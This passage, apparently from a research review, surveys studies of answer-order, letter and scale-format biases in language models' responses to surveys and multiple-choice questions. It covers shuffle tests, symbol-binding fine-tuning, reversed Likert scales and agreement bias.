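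In *Maya a1* (2026), a decision model's flip rate fell from 25.8% to 7.2% after training on shuffled options, but judging by a comparison with unshuffled training, the shuffling itself accounted for only a minor part of the fall.

### A census survey put to 43 models

Most of these experiments used questions with right answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner ran the shuffle test on survey questions instead. They took 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and gave them to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. None had been fine-tuned on opinions.

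They kept the letters in alphabetical order and asked each question with the option texts in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when the list was long. For each question with k options, they defined

```
A-bias = average P(A) over all orders − 1/k
```

Every model had a substantial bias toward choosing the option labeled "A". It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not reduce it noticeably.

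One of their examples asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months, which most people in the census answer with "no". The model gives "A. Yes" a probability of 0.82 and "B. No" 0.11. With the options swapped, it gives "A. No" 0.80 and "B. Yes" 0.15. After rescaling each pair to sum to 100%, "yes" gets 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, an average of 52%. A researcher who used only one order could report a strong preference for "yes" or for "no", depending on the order chosen.

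The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on almost every question, whatever their size. We would expect this from models that hardly use the option texts. If a model gives A 80% regardless of what A stands for, every text gets the same average share once each has appeared under each letter equally often. An even split after averaging therefore doesn't indicate a balanced view.

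Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so the content had some influence on them. They were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with opinion surveys, including the American Trends Panel questions behind OpinionQA, and got very similar results. This addresses the possible objection that a language model has no basis for answering census questions about an unnamed person. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost.

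Their results also offer a simpler explanation for some earlier findings about whose opinions models reflect. When a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it will seem most similar to whichever group's answers are spread most evenly. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were most aligned with moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. In those surveys, these groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories of ideology, income and religion.

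In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older open models such as GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, varying letter and position independently as in the four-version design above. On most questions, the models had significant letter and position preferences. The preference for A was usually stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in small models, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues' findings.

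They suspected that the models chose A more often because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word, and the small models began to favour I. They also tried labels that are about equally common in written English, such as R, S and N. Label preference became somewhat less widespread, but position preference grew substantially. The choice of labels can therefore affect which preference appears to dominate, which may partly explain why later studies disagree.

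### What passing and failing establish

A model passes the shuffle test on a question if it chooses the same option text in every order. A model trained on distributions passes if each text's probability stays about the same across orders. Passing rules out a pure label preference, a pure position preference and a memorised letter as explanations for the answer, so the model must be using the option texts.

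A model can pass the shuffling test without using the question. *Gated Against One Model* found that some models could recognise right answers from the options alone, and shuffling the options does not prevent this. A model would also pass if it always picked the most moderate option, always agreed, or had a stance tied to the multiple-choice format.

Failing the shuffling test shows that the layout affected the answer, but not that the model lacks a stance. A model may have a clear stance on some questions and choose by letter when the options seem about equally good. It may also have poor symbol binding, or be answering at random.

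The pattern of the flips can help distinguish these cases. If the model has a label preference, it will favour the same letter on most questions. If it has memorised letters, it will give the same letter for a question even when the option texts move, but that letter will vary from question to question. Flips that favour no letter or position are more likely to come from noise or poor symbol binding.

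Averaging over option orders removes the letter or position preference from the result, so a model that ignores the options and a model that is undecided between them can get the same score. A researcher needs the results for each order to tell them apart.

### An opinion-tuned model under the shuffle test

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the test to a model fine-tuned on opinions. They used LoRA to train seven models to predict the distribution of a country's answers to World Values Survey questions. Each prompt names the country and gives a question with lettered options. For example, 15.2% of respondents in Andorra chose option A, that they were very interested in politics.

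Cao and colleagues rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one before computing the loss. The model could therefore lower the loss only by changing how it divided probability among the letters, not by just learning to reply with a letter.

They trained on 150 questions in 46 countries. For testing, they combined these questions and a separate set about politics with countries inside and outside the training data. Their main score is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two distributions differ:

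```
JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),   where M = ½(P + Q)
and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / mₖ)
```

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and M is their average. Cao and colleagues report 1 − JSD, so a score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

In the shuffle test, the fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct answered the test questions with the options in a different order. The table also includes the model's scores before fine-tuning, measured only with the options in their original order.

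| Countries | Questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, options shuffled | Drop from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African, not in training | Seen in training | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.061 |
| Medium-GDP, not in training | Seen in training | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.815 | 0.075 |
| In training | New | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.753 | 0.024 |
| African, not in training | New | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.022 |
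| Medium-GDP, not in training | New | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.023 |

Shuffling the options hurt performance about three times as much on questions the model had seen in training as on new ones. Whether the country was new made no visible difference. Memorised letters would produce this pattern. Because the training targets were distributions, the model could have learned roughly how much probability each letter should get on each training question. That would mislead it when the option texts moved to different letters, but only on questions it had seen.

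The fine-tuned model also scored higher on the familiar questions, so its scores could drop further there. This doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. As a share of the improvement from fine-tuning, the drop was 26% and 32% on the familiar questions and 11–13% on the new ones.

The evidence for memorisation is indirect. The new questions are all about political interest, political culture and types of government, while the training questions cover subjects such as trust, corruption and migration. Answers to the new questions may be more or less sensitive to the order of the options for reasons unrelated to training. Shuffling also breaks up ordered scales, which could worsen the predictions of a model that has memorised nothing. This effect may be larger in one set than in the other. A cleaner test would assign questions to the training and test sets at random.

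Cao and colleagues consider the drop small compared with the effect of fine-tuning or the choice of model, and conclude that option order "is not a major concern" in their experiments. The comparison with fine-tuning is fair, since shuffling lowered the average score by 0.041 and fine-tuning had raised it by 0.210. Even after shuffling, all five scores are well above those of the original model, so letters and positions alone can't explain the result on familiar questions.

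The comparison with the choice of model holds only before fine-tuning, when the seven models' average scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.765. After fine-tuning, they ranged from 0.801 to 0.826, a smaller gap than the one shuffling caused.

Their control experiment suggests that the drop matters. They replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, which lowered the average score of the fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct by 0.037. They took such losses as a sign that fine-tuned models had learned to capture cultural differences. Shuffling the options lowered this model's score by slightly more, so the order of the options affected its accuracy about as much as the country whose people it was supposed to simulate.

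The results on new questions are also less impressive when compared with those of Llama3-8B-Base, the version without instruction tuning. With no fine-tuning on surveys and the options in their original order, the base model scored 0.749, 0.759 and 0.770 on the three sets of new questions. The fine-tuned Instruct model scored 0.753, 0.761 and 0.761 with the options shuffled. Much of the Instruct model's gain on new questions may therefore have come from undoing the effects of instruction tuning, which Cao and colleagues suggest had made it less sensitive to cultures. The base model's scores might also fall if its options were shuffled, so the comparison is only suggestive.

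Cao and colleagues do not report separate results for letters and positions, or a flip rate. They also do not report shuffled results for the model before fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether training on survey answers created the dependence on order or the model already had it.

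## Training on letters alone, and training that ties each letter to its text

Researchers have fine-tuned the same models on factual questions in several ways and compared which methods make the answers depend less on option order. Their results suggest that a preference for certain answer letters can persist even when the training data hardly reward it.

### Moving every right answer to one letter

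In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, two open models from 2023. They trained on about 100,000 questions for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, with the letter of the right answer as the only target. They then measured accuracy with the right answer to every test question moved to A, and repeated this for B, C and D.

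| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 54.6% | 65.7% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 59.2% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 61.5% |

The 7B model was 20 points more accurate when the correct answer was always A than when it was always B. The 13B model did best with B and worst with A, although it was trained on the same data.

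To put such results into one number, Xue and colleagues average the absolute changes in accuracy over the K letters:

```
bias = (1/K) × Σ |accuracy with all answers at letter i − original accuracy|
```

For the 7B model this is (11.1 + 9.0 + 3.8 + 6.8) / 4 = 7.7 points, and for the 13B model it is 3.8. The paper does not report the test for the models before fine-tuning, so these figures show a preference after training but not whether the training caused it.

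The test involves moving the right answer, so it only works on questions that have one. For a model trained towards one view, an experimenter could instead move the option that expresses that view.

### Agreement over all orders

Xue and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't require a right answer. They give the model each question with its options in every possible order, find the option text it picks most often, and compute the share of orders in which it picks that text. They call the average of this share across questions the proportion of plurality agreement.

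One example describes a driver who brakes to avoid a ball and a music teacher who teaches children the xylophone, and asks which of them did something wrong. Over the 24 orders of the answer options, the model blamed only the driver 11 times, both people 8 times and only the music teacher 5 times. It never chose the right answer, that neither did anything wrong. Agreement on this question is 11/24, or 46%, and would be the same if blaming the driver were correct.

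A model that always answers A picks each text in a quarter of the orders, so it gets 25% on four-option questions, the lowest possible value. Random answers give about 35%, because one text is usually picked more often than the others by chance. After training on letters alone, the two LLaMA2 models reached 78.9% and 80.5% on MMLU, so they mostly followed the option texts but were far from stable.

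### The symbol-binding hypothesis

A fine-tuned model can pick a wrong letter because it fails to identify the right answer. It can also identify the right answer's text but fail to connect it with its letter, and output a letter it is biased towards instead. Xue and colleagues propose that this second failure, weak symbol binding, is the main reason for letter bias after fine-tuning. If so, training that strengthens the connection between letters and texts should reduce the bias.

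The first check compared models trained on the letter alone with models trained on the letter and the option text. Bias and agreement moved in opposite directions in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered two models and six question sets.

This is weak evidence for the mechanism. Both numbers measure how answers change when the options are reordered, so we should expect one to rise as the other falls, whatever the cause. Xue and colleagues derive an approximate inverse relationship between the two. A model with perfect binding but a strong preference for A would also have high bias and low agreement. A more direct test would be to ask the model which letter stands beside a given text, which requires no judgment about the answer.

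### How even were the training letters?

Xue and colleagues found less bias on CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. After training on its answer letters, the 7B model still had a bias of 1.3 points and the 13B model 2.8 points. Each letter was the right answer to about a fifth of CSQA's training questions, while the shares for MMLU were 22.2% A, 25.8% B, 26.9% C and 25.1% D. Xue and colleagues suspected that the bias was closely related to this difference in the training data.

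The letter imbalance in MMLU looks too small to explain the result. A rule that ignores the question could lower the loss by only about 0.002 nats by learning how often each letter is correct. The 7B model also favoured A, the rarest letter in its training data. A simpler explanation is that CSQA was easier. The models answered about 80% of its questions correctly, compared with 55–59% for MMLU, so there were fewer questions where a letter preference could decide the answer.

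Balancing the letters is still worthwhile, because a survey with a fixed scale can be much more lopsided than MMLU. But the MMLU result suggests that near-balance alone does not remove a letter preference. Memorisation may be part of the reason. The models went through the training questions three times, and a model that memorises the answer letters can reach a low loss while keeping its old letter preference on unfamiliar questions.

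### Three changes to the target

Xue and colleagues then tried to strengthen symbol binding in three steps. The table shows the bias in points after each one.

| Training | 7B, MMLU | 13B, MMLU | 7B, CSQA | 13B, CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Letter and option text | 4.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Extra weight on the letter | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Penalty for wrong pairs | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

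The simplest change is to add the option text to the target, so a survey example's target would be "A. Top priority" instead of "A". This helped the 7B model on MMLU but made the 13B model worse. The order of the tokens may explain why the gain was unreliable. The model generates the letter first and can then copy the text from the prompt. Copying does teach which text goes with which letter, but the loss averages over all the target tokens, so the letter gets only a tenth of the weight in a ten-token target.

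Their next version therefore adds a term for the letter. If p is the probability of the right letter, the term is

```
0.1 × (1 − p)² × (−ln p)
```

This step matters most when the model is unsure. With a ten-token target, it raises the letter's weight by 64% when p is 0.2 and by 1% when p is 0.9. Compared with the previous version, it lowered the bias on MMLU from 4.7 to 3.0 points for the 7B model and from 5.6 to 3.1 points for the 13B model.

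The last step, which Xue and colleagues call Point-wise Intelligent Feedback, starts from the reweighted model and adds examples of what not to write. Each example combines the text of a wrong option with a random letter, such as "C. Important, but not a top priority" when that text really stands beside B. The training penalises the pair until its probability is low enough:

```
penalty = max(0, average log-probability of the pair's tokens − log λ)
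```

They chose the threshold λ on validation data, from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. The penalty lowered the bias on MMLU to 2.7 and 3.0 points, and accuracy rose slightly, to 55.0% and 60.0%. When they applied the penalty to the original LLaMA2-7B without the earlier steps, the bias was 7.9 points, no better than after training on letters.

The effect on agreement was also small. For the 7B model on MMLU, the full method cut the bias by about two-thirds but raised agreement only from 78.9% to 80.8%. A result in *Bits or permutations?* (2026) may explain this. If every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in how often a model picks each letter exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by the spread of its letter choices on the questions that flip. Training can therefore reduce letter bias by making the flips less one-sided, even if there are almost as many flips as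 before. Most of the 7B model's improvement seems to have come this way, which is less than the symbol-binding hypothesis would lead one to expect.

### Shuffled copies do nearly as well

Xue and colleagues compared the penalty with data augmentation, adding one copy of each training question with the letters and texts in a new random combination. On MMLU, the 7B model trained this way had a bias of 2.7 points, the same as the penalty gave, and training took about the same resources. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 54.3% compared with 55.0% with the penalty. They present the comparison as a point in favour of the penalty, but it also shows that shuffling removes as much bias without a special loss.

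In another experiment, they trained on all K! orderings of each question's K answer options. To keep the training set the same size, they used only 1/K! of the original questions, or one in 24 for a four-option dataset. The bias fell considerably, and they concluded that it stems primarily from the training data. This fits the memorisation explanation, because memorising one letter per question doesn't help when the answer's letter changes with the order. But the experiment also reduced the number of distinct questions, so it doesn't show that reordering alone lowered the bias.

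### From facts to opinions

These are old models, and the penalty's results on newer ones are mixed. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) retested it as a baseline for their own method, using the same agreement measure. On a condensed version of MMLU, the penalty raised agreement from 68.9% to 69.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 79.6% to 81.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 86.0% to 92.0% for Qwen3-32B.

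It is harder to judge how results on factual questions apply to opinions. A model has usually learned something about the right answer to a factual question in pretraining, and fine-tuning can draw on that knowledge. But when a researcher trains a model to hold a new opinion, the training letters are the main evidence of what that opinion is. A model with weak symbol binding may therefore learn the opinion badly, as well as express it badly on a test.

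Shuffled copies and the agreement measure can be used unchanged on opinion questions, since both work with option texts and need no correct answer. The penalty has to change because, for a four-option question, about a quarter of the wrong pairs match an option's text with its actual letter. Penalising those pairs teaches the model that the option is a wrong answer, which makes no sense for a survey answer that 34% of people gave. A researcher could penalise only the mismatched pairs, which are false whatever anyone's opinion is, but Xue and colleagues did not test this version.

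### Shuffling, voting and a parallel layout in Maya a1

*Maya a1* compares training on shuffled options with two other remedies. The model it tests, Laya, has 421 million parameters and never outputs an answer letter. It processes the question and all the options in one pass and scores each option from the hidden state at a marker placed before it. Most of the 951 test questions are sorting tasks, such as choosing the department that should handle a customer's message. A language model wrote the questions and their labels.

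Laya gave a different answer to 25.8% of the questions when the options changed position. The share was 54% in the third of questions where Laya's confidence was lowest and 8% in the third where it was highest.

The researchers then fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 examples with the right answers spread evenly over the positions. One version kept the options in a fixed order, and another reshuffled them for each of four passes. A third used a parallel layout, in which every option starts at the same position and the options cannot attend to each other. The last column of the table comes from a separate probe in which all 12 options had the same description, so any preference had to come from their positions or names.

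| Version | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Most favoured position ÷ least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Laya | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 |

Most of the drop in the flip rate came from learning the task. Shuffling lowered the rate by a further 4.2 points in this comparison, but that benefit varies between training runs. With different random seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it.

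The probe with identical options is the most relevant to opinions because it shows how the model chooses when the content gives it no reason to prefer an option. The shuffled model still favoured one position more than twice as much as another. An opinion-tuned model could likewise pass a shuffle test on questions where its training gave it a clear view, but choose by option position on other questions.

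Voting combines the model's answers from several orders of the options, with more confident answers counting for more, and doesn't change the model's weights. It raised the original model's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% and took 4.1 times the computation. Most of Laya's errors were the same in every order, so voting couldn't correct them.

The parallel layout almost eliminated flips with little loss of accuracy. The probe still detected a preference for particular option names.

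### Other training for stable answers

*Prism-1* found that larger models that answer with letters remain sensitive to option order even after training on shuffled options. After one pass through the shuffled training examples, reshuffling the options once still changed about 7% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. After three passes, it changed about 6%. When the models trained on shuffled options were asked which of two headlines drew more clicks, swapping the headlines changed 22% of Gemma's answers and 30% of Qwen's. Headline questions are closer to opinion questions than exam questions are, because either headline could plausibly win.

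*Prism-1* reads each option in a separate block that cannot attend to the other options, so reordering the options doesn't change its answers. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, hid the order of the options from Llama-2-7B in a similar way. The unfamiliar format had reduced accuracy in earlier work, so they trained the model to use it. Ordinary cross-entropy on the answer text lowered accuracy, but a loss that required the right answer to outscore the best wrong answer by a margin raised it, including on two sets of questions outside the training data.

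Designs in which the model reads each option alone suit unordered lists better than Likert scales. The meaning of "somewhat agree" depends partly on the other options, and the model has no information about whether "strongly agree" is also available. *Prism-1* acknowledges the same problem with options such as "none of the above".

Another approach is to train the model to answer consistently across option orders. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, compute the probability of each option's text in many orders and penalise deviations from its average, on a logarithmic scale. The loss does not use correct answers, so the method could apply to opinion questions. A model could satisfy this penalty by giving every option the same probability, so they add a second term that rewards confident answers. On factual benchmarks, the method reduced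 their measure of order dependence by more than half on average. For a model trained on answer distributions, the reward for confidence would push its answers away from the human distribution. Training to match that distribution could replace the reward, since it already prevents an even split on questions where people lean one way.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which makes answers with a high reward more likely. They sample answers to each four-option question with the options in five different orders. An answer gets one reward for being right and another for matching the most common choice across the orders. They compare each reward with the average over the five orders, so a model can't benefit from an order that happens to suit its letter preference. Agreement on the condensed MMLU rose from 68.9% to 81.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 77.9% for reinforcement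 learning without the changes for option order.

Their follow-up tests show a gap in ordinary shuffling, since stability under one kind of change did not guarantee stability under others. During training, letters and positions always moved together. On one benchmark that asks a model to choose the better of two responses, the trained model gave the same answer in both versions 87.2% of the time when letters and positions moved together, 62.8% when only the letters moved, and 66.9% when only the positions moved.

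### An opinion dataset without a letter advantage

These results suggest how to build opinion-training data so that a model gains little or nothing from learning a rule about labels or positions. None of the experiments trained a model on survey opinions, so this is partly an extrapolation.

For options with no natural order, the dataset can include every rotation of the list, which also balances the letters. If the target is a distribution, each option's share must move with its text. All versions of a question should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, because a model that has seen one version has already learned part of the answer to the others.

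An ordered scale can run forwards in one copy of a question and backwards in another. For a scale with average answers of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, this changes the average shares of the letters to 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. A rule that ignores the question can then beat even guessing by at most 0.02 nats, down from 0.28. On five-point scales, the neutral option is third in both directions, so reversal doesn't separate "neutral" from "C" or from third place. Reversal also assumes that people would have given the same answers to a reversed list.

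The dataset can separate labels from positions by using several sets of symbols, such as A–D, P–S and 1–4, and sometimes printing them out of order. The models also need enough ordinary examples, or the unusual format may itself cause problems.

Finally, the training data can include both a statement and its negation, for example "The government should spend more on education" and "The government should not spend more on education", with the target answer reversed. Agreeing with everything then has no advantage. This is straightforward when a researcher chooses the view to instil, but training on human answer distributions this way requires new data, because people's answers to a negated statement may not mirror their answers to the original.

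| Step | Rule that loses its advantage | Evidence from training experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the letters | Favouring one label on every question | Tested on facts; a clear bias remained with nearly even letters |
| Use several orders | Memorised letters and fixed positions | Tested on facts and sorting tasks; it reduced order dependence but did not remove it |
| Vary labels separately from positions | Treating a label and its usual place as one cue | Untested in these experiments; training that moved both together left a weakness |
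| Use both polarities | Agreeing with every statement | Untested in these experiments |

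## Reversing, renumbering and rewording the answer scale

Shuffling suits answer options that have no natural order. The points on a Likert scale are ordered, and shuffling them can disrupt the answers of even a model that otherwise expresses a clear opinion. For ordered answers, researchers therefore use changes that keep the points in sequence, such as reversing the scale or adding points to it.

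### Why ordered scales need their own tests

The answers on a five-point scale can appear in 120 orders, but only the original order and its exact reverse run steadily from one end of the scale to the other. In the other 118, the numbering doesn't match the order of the answers' meanings. If a model changes its answer under one of those 118 orders, the cause could be a habit of picking certain digits or the strange order itself.

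An experimenter can reverse a scale in two ways. One is to leave the digits in place and swap the words, so that 1 changes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which gives people and models the same short scenarios to rate, does this, as does *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) with 1–7 scales. The other is to list the options in reverse order, keeping each digit beside its usual words. The first method changes both the digit and the position of "strongly disagree", while the second changes only its position. Using both can therefore separate a tendency to pick a certain digit from a tendency to pick a certain position.

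When the words have moved to other digits, the experimenter has to convert the answers back before comparing them:

```
converted answer = lowest digit + highest digit − answer given
```

Suppose a model answers 2 on a 1–6 scale and 3 on the reversed scale, which converts to 4. The average, 3, estimates the model's position, and half the difference, 1, estimates its pull towards low digits. Both numbers are needed because a model that always answers 1 would get converted scores of 1 and 6, and their average, 3.5, would look perfectly neutral.

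A flip rate treats a change of one step and a change of five steps alike. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two answer distributions are by counting how many scale steps the probability must move. On a scale with K equally spaced points, it is

```
W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|,   for k = 1 to K − 1
```

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below point k. If all of a model's answers move from 1 to 2, the distance is 1, and if they move from 1 to 6, it is 5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Cao and colleagues used, takes its maximum value in both cases. Dividing W by K − 1 makes scales with different numbers of points comparable.

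### A model trained to answer 1

Suppose a researcher wants a model to oppose public spending and trains it on statements that favour spending, such as "The federal government should spend more on education". Each statement has a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), and the target answer is always 1. A model could fit these data perfectly by producing the digit 1, choosing the first option, disagreeing with every statement, or opposing public spending. The table shows the answer each rule predicts when the prompt changes.

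| Change to the prompt | Digit habit | Position habit | Habit of disagreeing | Stance against spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words reversed, digits in place | 1, "strongly agree" | 1, "strongly agree" | 6, "strongly disagree" | 6, "strongly disagree" |
| List printed upside down | 1, "strongly disagree" | 6, "strongly agree" | 1, "strongly disagree" | 1, "strongly disagree" |
| Scale changed to 0–10 | 1, one step from the end | 0, "strongly disagree" | 0, "strongly disagree" | 0, "strongly disagree" |
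| Word labels only | No trained answer | First option, "strongly disagree" | "Strongly disagree" | "Strongly disagree" |
| Statement negated ("should not spend more") | 1, "strongly disagree" | 1, "strongly disagree" | 1, "strongly disagree" | 6, "strongly agree" |

Negating the statement is the only change here that distinguishes a stance from a habit of disagreeing. A model with any of the three habits would disagree with the negated statement, and so appear to support the spending it was trained to oppose.

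Changing to a 0–10 scale is a weak test on its own, because all four rules predict 0 or 1. Reversing the new scale as well gives clearer predictions. The digit habit still leads to 1 and the position habit to 0, but the other two rules lead to 10. The experimenter then has to read the whole number, because some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, and the first token alone can't distinguish 1 from 10.

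Reversal also can't expose a habit of choosing the middle, since the midpoint doesn't move. A model that answers 3 to everything on a 1–5 scale would pass every reversal test. In their paper on *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report that 67% of the models they tested chose the middle category significantly more often when given a five-point scale, and 89% did so with an 11-point scale.

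### Reversed scales and untuned models

The largest tests of ordered scales use models that had not been fine-tuned on opinions. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,235 questions from OpinionQA and gave each one six option orders and five alternative answer scales, which varied in wording, number of points and direction. They tested eight open-weight models from four families, in base and instruction-tuned form, using four formats for the option labels. They applied a standard from survey research that the same respondent should give the same answer to equivalent versions of a question.

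The base models failed it. They favoured options near the start of the list, changed their answers when the labels changed, and sometimes gave no usable answer. In some cases, they took opposite sides of the same question depending on how the scale was presented. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* also found that base models gave significantly more invalid answers than instruction-tuned ones and tended to list several options. A program that recorded the first valid digit in such a list could wrongly count it as a preference for 1.

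Kandlinger and colleagues found that instruction tuning roughly halved the variance of the answers, and that the tuned models treated scales with the same meaning as equivalent. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29%, for example from one scale step to 0.7. This is a clear improvement, but it isn't evidence of a stance, because a model that moved towards the middle of every scale would also show less variance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that a preference for A can survive instruction tuning.

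Kandlinger and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more consistent on randomly ordered options when the labels were removed. They attribute this to conflicts in symbol binding. In a shuffled list, "strongly disagree" might be labeled 4 and "agree" labeled 1, so the model has to ignore what the order of the labels suggests. But removing the labels could make the test harder for an opinion-tuned model trained only on labels, because it also removes the tokens the model was trained to output.

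Kreutner and colleagues reversed the answer options for nine instruction-tuned models but kept the digits in place. They report the share of answers that were fully robust to each change. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Robust to reversed options | Robust to a change in whether the scale has a middle option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 68% | 53% |
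| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 3% |

Within the Llama family, larger models were mostly more robust, but reversing the scale affected Mistral-7B less than a Llama model ten times its size. All nine models favoured the last option, whereas Kandlinger and colleagues' base models favoured early ones. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Checking only for a preference for the top of the scale would have missed this.

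### How large is the effect?

A change in a model's answer matters more if it is large compared with real differences between people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) made this comparison for five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which had been fine-tuned on opinions. It used 180 survey questions with four-point scales and human answers from 15 countries.

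The researchers asked each question with the scale running in both directions, for example from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important" and the reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with only the digit or with the words. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most random variation, and averaged three runs.

All five models changed their answers significantly. Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and found that the average shift often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model resembles one country or another depending on which way the scale runs.

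The benchmark of 0.114 is about a third of a step on a four-point scale. However, the paper's formula multiplies each format's average by its share of the answers, so for two formats that each account for half the answers, it gives half the difference between the averages. If the formula is taken literally, exceeding the benchmark would require a shift of about two-thirds of a step, and the effect of the format would be larger than the comparison suggests.

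### Changing the number of points

Adding a midpoint can change the result more than reversing the scale. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score.

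They conclude that the forced choice had produced much of the apparent bias. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the ranking depends on excluding a neutral answer. GPT-4o may have a weak preference that it expresses only when it has to choose. It may also have learned to answer neutrally, again out of habit, whenever someone asks it to compare the value of lives. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a simple position habit is a less likely source of the four-point ranking.

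In a second experiment, the same five models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had a statistically significant effect on five of the six cultural dimensions, but the effects were small, at most 0.09 on the normalised scale.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used a wider range of scales, with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions. It tested three instruction-tuned models, none of them opinion-tuned, on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. The answer format substantially changed the measured results and could reverse rankings.

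One BBQ item describes a girl who finds a maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Mistral-7B chose "the boy" from a list of options. Asked to rate the statement "The boy is bad at math" from 1 to 5, it answered 2, which is on the disagreement side. A model may pick the boy as the more likely of the two without accepting a general claim about him, so neither answer has to come from a label habit.

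The same problem affects OpinionQA, because only about 40% of its answer sets have a clear order. The rest include options such as "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference", which have no scale to reverse. The study turns each option into a separate statement to agree or disagree with. This also allows a consistency check, because agreeing with all three statements would be incoherent.

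### A preference for "No" or a demand for more evidence

A model that agrees with incompatible statements may have an agreement bias, a tendency to agree whatever the statement is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which measures models' political leanings with five-point scales, names this bias as a risk and recodes the items so that a high score always has the same political meaning. Recoding alone doesn't remove the bias. A model that agrees with everything will still look left-wing if eight of ten statements are left-wing.

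The opposite habit, a preference for "No", can be just as misleading. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate this preference from caution. Its questions are about tools and have right answers. For example, the model has to say whether using a humidifier in a very dry room is a wise choice. Each question has an evidence score, the number of steps by which the action brings the room closer to normal. The humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. "Yes" is correct when the score is above zero.

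They then fit a curve to each model's answers:

```
P(Yes) = σ( a × (evidence score − τ) )
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope a, called the sensitivity, measures how well the model distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The criterion τ is the score at which the curve reaches 50%. A model with a positive τ answers "Yes" less often than the evidence justifies. With reasoning switched off, τ was positive for 18 of the 21 models for which it could be estimated well.

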